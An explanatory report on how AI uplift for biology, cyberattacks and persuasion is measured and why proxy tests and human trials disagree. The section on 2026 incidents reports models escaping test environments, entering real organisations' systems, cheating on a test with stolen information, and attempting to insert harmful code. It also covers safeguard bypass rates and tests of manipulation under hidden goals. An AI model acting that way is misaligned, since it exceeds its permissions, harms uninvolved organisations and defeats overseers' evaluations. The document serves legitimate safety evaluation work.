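Refusals can lower a plan's grade, just as they can lower a test score. In Scale AI's study, the models had safeguards, but about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past them. That figure comes from an automated reading of participants' comments, so it includes anyone who had trouble but didn't mention it. Anthropic removed the safeguards for its trials, but that version of Mythos 5 still refused or held back on a small fraction of dangerous tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions.

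Short time limits are a more general problem. Participants in Anthropic's recent virus trials had 16 hours, and Amazon's had six hours to write a plan and four to revise it. A real attacker might spend months. Amazon told its graders not to mark down a brief plan if it covered the necessary steps, which corrects for hurried writing, but a plan could still lose marks for leaving out steps that its writer had no time to research.

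More time would help the control group too, so it wouldn't necessarily increase the uplift. Zhang provides the best evidence on this, having recorded people's answers every half hour. On most sets of problems, scores rose over time for people with AI and hardly changed for people without it. This suggests that longer trials would find more uplift, at least for novices. The long virology task was again the exception, with AI users' scores falling slightly over time.

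People who only write a plan also have no chance to learn from failure. Graders count an error in a protocol as final, but someone in a laboratory would see that the step had failed and could ask the model why. How much this would help depends on how well the model corrects itself, and the experts who tested Mythos 5 found that it recovered poorly when they pointed out its mistakes.

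## Cyber: when the model can do the task without the person

In biology, a person has to do the physical work, however good the model's advice is. Most cyberattacks take place on computers, so a model that can run programs and use a network may be able to carry out the whole attack. A test of the model alone then measures something much closer to the actual harm, while a trial that measures how much the model helps a person may miss most of the danger.

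### Four kinds of proxy test

Evaluators use four main kinds of proxy test in cybersecurity, which run from simple questions to real software.

| Proxy test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether the model knows how attacks and defences work | Whether it can carry out an attack |
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | Whether it can break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text (the "flag") | Linking many steps together and staying unnoticed |
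| Simulated networks, or "cyber ranges" | Whether it can get from a first foothold to control of an organisation's network | Usually live defenders, real users and the clutter of an old network |
| Real software | Whether it can find and exploit flaws that nobody planted | Choosing a victim, reaching the software and avoiding arrest |

None of these tests includes a human attacker, so none measures what the attacker's own skill would add.

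The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built harder tests since 2023 as models have mastered the earlier ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could solve its expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

AISI also uses its puzzle results to calculate a "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long an expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the best models' time horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026.

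Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend and solved nearly all the puzzles. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, which take experts eight to 12 hours, on every attempt. AISI had capped how much text the models could process on each task. Without the cap, they succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

A model that scores high on a test may do worse on new problems. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's results, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the new ones may be harder.

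The security company Irregular tests models on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database and one in a common browser. The testers had switched off one of the browser's protections, so that flaw would not normally be enough to take over the browser.

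Neither model solved any of the challenges that Irregular rated "Elite", and neither succeeded against a fully hardened target. But Irregular's ratings are predictions of difficulty, and they don't match the models' results. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and only 30% of the "Medium" ones. Its failure on the Elite challenges is therefore weak evidence of what the next model will be unable to do.

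### A simulated network with no planted weakness

One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and a later version succeeded in six of ten. The network had planted weaknesses and no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

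AISI then spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately built way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts the counts at 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

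*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways the range was easier than a real target. Its machines had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to signs of an attack. AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

The result therefore doesn't show that these models could take over a company with an alert security team. But it does answer one objection to the earlier ranges, that models might only be good at finding weaknesses testers had left for them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

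### The trial with 157 people

Few controlled trials have compared people with and without AI on cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports what appears to be the largest. RAND ran it for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, with 157 participants who were either novices or had some technical background. Half, chosen at random, could use models such as o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Everyone attempted three attack chains, each a series of challenges that together make up an attack.

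In the trial, uplift in completing the chains was generally insignificant. On the easiest chain, novices' success rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI, and technical participants' was 5 points higher. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

These results are far from ruling out a real effect. If half of the participants were novices, there were only about 39 novices in each group, and the 18-point gain has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. On the harder chains, so few people succeeded that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect, which was also the problem in the Active Site laboratory trial.

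AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the models gave people some basic skills or enough motivation to keep going. If this also happens outside the trial, AI may increase the number of people who attempt attacks, and a success rate does not measure that number.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was significant. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups.

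*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a larger comparison from a three-day capture-the-flag competition, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Overall, teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as teams without it. Elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many as elite teams without it, while less-skilled teams did worse with AI.

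That is the opposite of RAND's pattern, in which novices seemed to gain more. RAND's figure comes from its easiest chain, where skilled people may have had less room to improve. Directing an agent on hard problems may also take skill. But the competition teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the elite teams that used it may have been stronger to begin with.

Without more trials, researchers can ask experts to estimate uplift. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) starts with estimates of the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI, based on past cases and threat intelligence. A panel of experts then judges how those estimates would change if attackers used a model with a given benchmark score. This makes the assumptions explicit, but the results depend on the experts' judgement, and virologists' forecasts for the laboratory trial were far too high.

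### When the person becomes the weak part

RAND later gave the same challenges to models that could act for themselves. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands on a computer. The models solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful cyber knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

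The models were newer than those in the trial, and they could carry out the work instead of only giving advice. RAND did not test these two changes separately, so the comparison doesn't show how much each one contributed. One model also used progress that another had left behind on a target system, which saved some time and money.

A calculation shows how much the second change could matter. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. If it works alone, it completes the attack about 90% of the time. If it works through a novice who carries out each instruction correctly only 85% of the time, the success rate falls to about 18%. An uplift trial with a chatbot would measure the 18% rate, even though an attacker who hands the job to an agent would succeed about 90% of the time. Zhang found a milder form of this problem in biology, where models alone often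 scored higher than the novices using them.

Uplift is still the right quantity to measure. If the company with the baking app sold a robot that baked the bread, a beginner would only have to switch it on, and the uplift would be the robot's success rate minus the beginner's own. Across RAND's two studies, people without AI almost never completed the harder chains, and an agent solved every challenge in them, so the uplift for anyone who can use the agent could be close to 100 percentage points.

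That estimate assumes a novice can set up the agent and give it the task. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could solve the challenges. This is plausible but untested, because the researchers ran the agent themselves. A short trial could check whether novices can start the agent and recover when it gets stuck. It would not need to test them without AI, since RAND has already done that.

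Some thresholds don't involve a human user. OpenAI defines its highest cyber threshold by what a model can do "without human intervention", so a trial of assisted novices could not show that a model is below it.

A real attacker would still have to get hold of a capable model and get past its safeguards. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But an attacker can try again after a refusal, so this doesn't mean the safeguards would stop 91.5% of attackers.

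Agents also let one person attempt more attacks. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors more than it changes their goals. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts. A trial that records whether each participant completes one attack would miss this uplift, which may matter most for attackers who are already skilled.

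### How defenders change the result

A model can do very well on an unmonitored network and still fail when a defender is watching. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and each step has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who stops the attack. A model that always finishes when nobody is watching would then succeed only about 19% of the time.

Avoiding detection is also where recent progress looks weakest. In Irregular's set of shorter tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success both at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws. It scored only 52% at avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. A developer that looked only at the first two scores would overestimate the danger to a well-defended organisation.

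But a 19% success rate is not very reassuring when an attacker can easily make many attempts. An attacker who tried ten such organisations would get into at least one about 88% of the time, if the attempts were independent. The total number of successful attacks could rise a great deal even if the danger to any one well-defended organisation is modest.

Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They acknowledge that such tests cost much more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A model would look more dangerous against a weak security team than against a strong one, so evaluators would have to say which kind of organisation the test represents.

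### When models under test entered real systems

In 2026, several models attacked real organisations during cyber tests, which provides some evidence about what models can do outside a simulation. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. CSIS reports that the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test.

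The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic later found a fourth incident that its first review had missed.

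AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations, in ten of 122 runs. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project, but a human reviewer blocked it. AISI found no resulting harm. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems that summer, and that most of the models got in by basic means.

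These incidents show that models can sometimes break into real organisations that had not prepared for the test. They also weaken the argument that simulations exaggerate the danger because real targets have defenders. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

But unplanned incidents can't provide a success rate. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, but that total includes every run that might have had internet access, not just attempts to enter a real system. AISI's figure of ten runs out of 122 is the rate at which agents went beyond their task, and their most serious attempts failed. Both counts also leave out incidents that nobody noticed.

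An incident also can't measure uplift, because there is no control group. If a model breaks into a system by guessing a weak password, many people could have done the same without AI. The OpenAI case is stronger evidence of advanced ability, since the models exploited a previously unknown flaw, but it doesn't show how often they could do it again.

In a follow-up to the incidents, Anthropic recreated one situation in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These figures measure the models' willingness to act outside the limits of a test, so a lower figure doesn't mean that a model is less able to carry out an attack when a malicious user asks for one.

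The incidents have also made realistic testing harder. AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most work only after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring. The new controls make testing safer, but an agent that lacks tools a real attacker could download may score too low.

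### Whether to subtract what defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws, repair software and investigate attacks. After the OpenAI incident, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, according to CSIS. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests that measure only attacks leave out these gains, so a developer might argue for subtracting the gains from its estimate of uplift.

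Suppose attackers get into 10% of organisations without AI and 40% with it. If every organisation also used AI for defence, attackers with AI would get into only 15%. AI therefore raises the attackers' success rate by 30 percentage points if no organisation uses it for defence, and by 5 points if they all do. If only half do, the average success rate is 27.5%, but an attacker who can identify the organisations without AI defences still succeeds 40% of the time.

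*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists this choice of target among attackers' advantages, along with needing only one success. It also lists advantages for defenders, who outnumber attackers and can force them through several layers of protection. Which side gains more from AI therefore depends on how quickly each adopts it.

The evidence so far is mixed. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Yet software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Defenders may have kept up, or attackers may have been slow to adopt the new models. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed.

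Defenders don't always have equal access either, because safeguards can block legitimate security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates, and that OpenAI responded by offering vetted users a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

This gives defenders a head start that may not last long. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, but Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 as nearly as good at hacking only a month later. AISI found that freely downloadable models lagged the best models on cyber tests by six to ten months in 2025 and had since narrowed the gap.

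A developer should therefore estimate uplift and total harm separately. Uplift is what an attacker gains from the model, and subtracting defenders' gains would hide the danger to organisations that have not adopted AI. The estimate of total harm should account for defenders' gains, but only from protections that organisations will have in place by the time attackers can get the model. A trial could measure AI's effects on both attack and defence by randomly giving it to some attackers and some defenders, then comparing all four combinations of attackers and defenders with and without AI.

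## Persuasion: when the human experiment is the cheap test

Testing whether a model can change people's minds is much cheaper than testing whether it can help them in a laboratory. Researchers can recruit thousands of people online, ask for their opinions, have them talk to a model for ten minutes and ask again. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, put the cost at about $2.39 per conversation, including the participant's pay, the recruitment site's fees and the cost of running the model. At that price, an experiment with 1,000 people in each of two groups would cost less than $5,000, compared with $1.9 million for the laboratory trial of novices.

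Persuasion experiments are also closer to the real harm than biology trials, because they measure real changes of opinion, while biology trials have to substitute a harmless virus for a dangerous one. Their main limit is ethical. The worries about persuasion include fraud, political manipulation and recruitment to violent groups, and no experimenter can try to talk people into joining a terrorist group, so proxy tests are still the only option for the worst topics.

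### What the proxy tests leave out

In the simplest proxy test, a person or another model reads two arguments and picks the more persuasive one, but people often disagree about which one that is. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of human raters made the same choice only 56% of the time, while a model judge matched the majority of raters 72% of the time. Averaging over many judgements helps. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) found that raters agreed little on single items but produced a stable overall ranking of 22 debaters.

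A stable ranking can still measure the wrong thing, because an argument that sounds persuasive may not change anyone's mind. Chen and colleagues write that how persuasive an argument sounds is rarely correlated with how much it changes minds, and they criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on raters' impressions when it assessed its o1 model. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, make the milder claim that people's opinion of a message and its power to persuade often go together, but that making a message more appealing doesn't necessarily change attitudes.

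Some evidence supports using models as judges. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a model judge scored human replies from online debates in which users had marked the replies that changed their view. Its scores separated those replies well from the rest. But this shows only that the judge can tell persuasive human arguments from unpersuasive ones. Ranking several leading models is probably harder, because they all argue fluently.

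A second kind of test replaces the human listener with a model. In 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reported a test in which o4-mini played a voter while other models tried to move it towards a randomly chosen position. Nearly all of them succeeded more than half the time. OpenAI has used a game in which the model plays a con artist trying to get a simulated target to donate money. These tests are quick and can cover topics that would be unethical to try on people. But a simulated listener has no friends, party loyalty or money of its own, and it doesn't lose interest and leave the conversation as a person might.

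Other tests measure only whether the model tries to persuade, not how the listener reacts. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, wrote 600 topics, ranging from harmless facts to incitement to violence, and had an evaluator model decide whether each message was an attempt at persuasion. They found that many models would argue for harmful acts that they always refused to help with directly. This is useful evidence about safeguards, but an unpersuasive model that always tries would look more dangerous on this test than a highly persuasive one that usually refuses.

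If all these tests measured the same ability, they would rank models in roughly the same order. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests and ran them on the same 15 models. The average correlation between rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was 0.25 across the eight reliable tests and about 0 among the five frontier models. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two of the nine tests and last on another.

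Refusals explain part of the disagreement. One test asked models to write paragraphs supporting false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs, which lowered its score. When it argued for the claim, it convinced the simulated listener 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. But excluding direct refusals from all the tests raised the average correlation only to 0.34, so the tests also seem to measure different things.

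Dementaviciute and colleagues compared the proxies only with one another. Nobody seems to have run a range of these proxies and a large human experiment on the same current models, although the human experiment would be fairly cheap.

### What happens when people talk to the models

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The leading models moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points on average. An average shift of that size could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a long way, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's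 effect remained.

The experiments had enough participants to measure very small effects. Giving the model personal information about the participant added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64).

The experiments also show that a developer can't infer a model's persuasiveness from its size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), which are both thought to be larger. An older version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the March version, moved them by 8.6.

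In these experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion, then used it to choose among possible replies. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive, but frontier models only about 0.6 points more. A proxy built from measured attitude change can therefore pick out more persuasive messages, though it helped much less with the models that developers worry about most.

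Personalisation looked more powerful in a well-known earlier experiment. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some of the opponents received personal information about them. Compared with a human opponent who had no such information, GPT-4 with it raised the odds that people would agree more with their opponent by 81% (95% interval 26% to 161%). The often-quoted figure that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time, which leaves out ties, comes from those odds of 1.81 to 1. Neither figure is a shift in percentage points.

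The paper originally reported that personalised GPT-4 also did significantly better than GPT-4 without the information (P = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, which changed this to P = 0.07. The estimated difference in odds is still large, at 49%, but the interval runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The evidence suggests personalisation helps a little, and the largest experiment gives the most precise estimate.

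### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or a model. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. Across the four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. The table covers the three experiments on political opinion, in which AI shifted people's opinions by about 13 points.

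| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

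Much of AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They also disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI text. Real campaign workers can paste in prepared answers, so AI's lead over them may be smaller.

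Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied.

The effects had mostly faded when the team surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

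### Google DeepMind's studies of manipulation

Google DeepMind tests for harmful manipulation, which, unlike honest persuasion, bypasses or undermines a person's ability to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. The model had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards a riskier fund. Some participants talked to a version told to use manipulative tactics, and others to a version given only the goal and an instruction not to deceive.

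The control group read cards that argued for one side. This is a harder comparison than a chat about something non-political, because the cards are persuasive too. If an AI moved people by ten points and the cards moved them by six, the AI's measured effect would be only four points.

Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios instead of percentage points. Both versions of the model beat the cards on most measures in finance and public policy. In health, the version instructed to manipulate was better than the cards at reversing people's preferences, but the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening them. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every measure. A reassuring result on one topic in one country is therefore weak evidence about other topics or countries.

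These studies include a direct check of a proxy, how often a model used manipulative tactics, against the model's effect on people. In the public policy conversations, a model judge looked for eight such tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the version instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% from the other version. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

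Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion. They may have put people off, or the model may have used them when people were already resisting. Either way, counting tactics describes a model's behavior without measuring how persuasive it is.

### From a paid conversation to a real campaign

A persuasion experiment measures the effect on real people, but it still differs from a real campaign. For example, most experiments record opinions, while the goal of a campaign is usually to get people to act.

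In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave 14,779 UK adults the chance to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the study with professional canvassers, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

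AI can affect actions as well as opinions, at least when the action takes little effort. But the strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Across the 15 conditions in the first petition experiment, the correlation between the effects on opinions and on signatures was 0.05. With so few conditions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the two may still be moderately related.

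A developer that measures only opinions can also miss a model that is good at getting supporters to act. AI changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, but it increased signing mainly among people who already agreed.

Another difference is that participants in these experiments are paid for their attention. The conversations with expert persuaders and the AI systems compared with them lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would talk to a stranger's chatbot for that long without being paid.

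A campaign also has to reach people. Chen and colleagues tested this with advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (about 0.9%) had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages. In their survey experiment, a conversation raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points at first, and the effect was about 5 points five weeks later.

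Suppose a campaign shows the same advertisement to a million people. About 8,800 of them would talk to the chatbot, and a lasting effect of 5 points would add about 440 supporters. Averaged over everyone who saw the advertisement, the effect is 0.044 points (5 × 0.0088). If all million people had talked to the chatbot, as everyone in the survey experiment's AI group did, the same 5-point effect would have added 50,000 supporters.

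Reach depends on who is persuading. A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't need to advertise to get people to talk to it. If a fifth of the million people already discussed politics with its chatbot, and the company steered those conversations with the same effect, it would gain 10,000 supporters. Repeated conversations might add to the effect or keep it from fading, but these experiments did not test that.

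Chen and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per lasting supporter, compared with $100 for video advertising. This comparison is too favourable to chatbots, because the researchers assumed that only 1% of a video's effect in a survey would survive in the real world but did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. Using the median estimate, 14%, would cut the cost of video advertising to about $7.

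### Helping a human persuader

In most of these experiments, the model does the persuading. An uplift trial in the strict sense would compare human persuaders with and without AI help. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Persuasion researchers have often tested the first two, but seldom people with AI.

The coaching of elite debaters comes closest. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions in which they could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), which is not statistically significant. The study compared the debaters before and after coaching, without an uncoached control group, and they had no AI help during the conversations. It therefore measures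 how much people improved after AI coaching, which may be much less than they would improve while using AI.

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) did test live help. The experiment randomly gave one person in a political conversation an assistant that suggested messages. The conversations improved, but neither person's policy positions changed. The assistant was designed to improve divisive conversations, so the result is weak evidence about an assistant built to persuade.

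A person using AI could be less or more persuasive than the AI alone. Someone who rewrote the model's messages slowly and badly would lose much of the model's advantage, much as novices in biology often scored below the models they were using. But people may listen more to a friend or a doctor than to a stranger, so a trusted person using the model's arguments might be more persuasive than either the person or the model alone. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only strangers, and Akbulut and colleagues did not examine people who use AI to produce manipulative material.

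The largest uplift for a campaign or a fraudster may come from holding more conversations. At the debaters' basic pay of £30 an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs about £7 in wages. Chen and colleagues paid about five cents per conversation to run the model. The same budget could pay for more than a hundred times as many conversations, if the campaign could find enough people willing to talk. As with cyberattacks, an experiment that measures only one attempt would miss this gain.

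## Finding out why two results disagree, and using trials to calibrate cheap tests

When a model scores high on a proxy test but an uplift trial finds no clear effect, one of the tests may be wrong, or they may have measured different things. Five checks help to tell which. The model, the people and the task are worth comparing first, because a developer can usually check them from its records, and a mismatch may mean there is no conflict to explain.

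In an invented example, a developer's model scores 70% on laboratory troubleshooting questions, where experts average 40%. In a trial with 100 people per group, 12 complete a laboratory task with the model and 10 complete it without AI. The risk ratio is 1.2, and the developer had decided beforehand that a doubling would be material.

### Did both tests use the same model?

The developer should compare the exact model version, the safeguards, the available tools and the effort put into elicitation behind the two results, since these can differ even when the model's name is the same. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as evidence about one specific configuration, not about AI in general.

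Outsiders often can't make this comparison. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interviewee who finds it hard to tell from published model reports whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something at length.

If the proxy test used a stronger set-up than the trial, the trial's result applies only to the weaker one, and the developer can't use it to lower its estimate of what the model can do. The developer can easily test whether this difference explains the conflict by putting the same questions to the model exactly as the trial's participants had it. If the score stays high, the difference in set-up isn't the cause.

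In the hypothetical example, the 70% score came from a version of the model that never refused and could search the web, while trial participants used the public product. The public product scores 50%, and refusals account for most of the difference. The trial is therefore partly evidence that the safeguards work, so it doesn't justify removing them.

### Did both tests concern the same people?

Hong and colleagues note that many biology tests use questions that experts wrote in technical language, yet people often read the scores as predictions of how useful a model is to novices. A model can score high on these tests and still have no clear effect in a trial if novices can't describe their problems well enough to get good answers. In that case the trial is evidence only about novices, and the developer should treat the model's effect on trained people as untested.

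In the invented case, the threat model concerns biology graduates, but the trial recruited people with no laboratory experience. To check whether this difference matters, the developer can ask people from each group to describe the same failed experiments in their own words, then give those descriptions to the model. The public product's score falls from 50% to 30% with the novices' descriptions, but only to 47% with the graduates'.

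This suggests graduates would get better advice. But they would also do better without the model, so only a trial with graduates can measure their uplift. Until someone runs one, the developer can't rule out uplift for the people it worries about.

### Did both tests cover the same step?

A set of questions often covers one step of a project, while a trial covers several, so the developer should find out where participants stopped. In the laboratory trial, for example, people could try to produce the virus only after they had grown cells, so the low success rate for the virus partly reflects failures to grow cells.

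In the invented case, 60 of the 88 people who failed with the model stopped before they reached anything that the troubleshooting questions cover. So both results may be right. The model is good at troubleshooting, but most participants never got far enough to benefit. The developer should still treat that ability as dangerous, because an attacker who can manage the early stages would benefit from it.

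Another trial could start everyone at the troubleshooting stage, with the earlier work already done for them. Comparing only the people who reached that stage in the old trial would be quicker, but it could mislead because the model may have helped some weaker participants get through the early stages. The AI group at the later stage would then be less able, on average, than the group without AI.

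A trial also covers only one route to the harm. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

### Could the trial have detected a material effect?

The invented trial's 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.5 to 2.7. A fivefold increase is very unlikely, but a doubling is still possible, so the trial does not contradict the high score. The developer should treat the question of material uplift as open.

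A larger trial could settle it. If the model makes no difference, a trial with about 300 people per group would have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. An easier task would also help because more people would succeed, which would narrow the interval.

More participants won't help if even good advice makes no difference on the task. A developer can test for this by adding a small group who can consult a human expert. If the expert's advice doesn't help them either, the trial could not have detected good advice from a model, and the developer should change the task before recruiting anyone else.

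### Did the control group stay free of AI?

When people in a trial's control group use AI, the trial usually underestimates uplift. If it still finds a clear effect, the true effect is probably larger. Finding no effect is weaker evidence of safety than it would otherwise be.

In the invented case, 15 of the 100 control participants, including five of the ten who succeeded, later admit to using a chatbot at home. Excluding all 15 leaves 5 successes among 85 people in the control group and raises the risk ratio from 1.2 to 2.0, with an interval from about 0.8 to 5.6.

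The new figure isn't reliable either, because people who break the rules to succeed may be more determined than the rest. Finding out how those 15 people would have done without AI would take a new trial with closer supervision, because no reanalysis of the existing data can show it.

### What to do after the five checks

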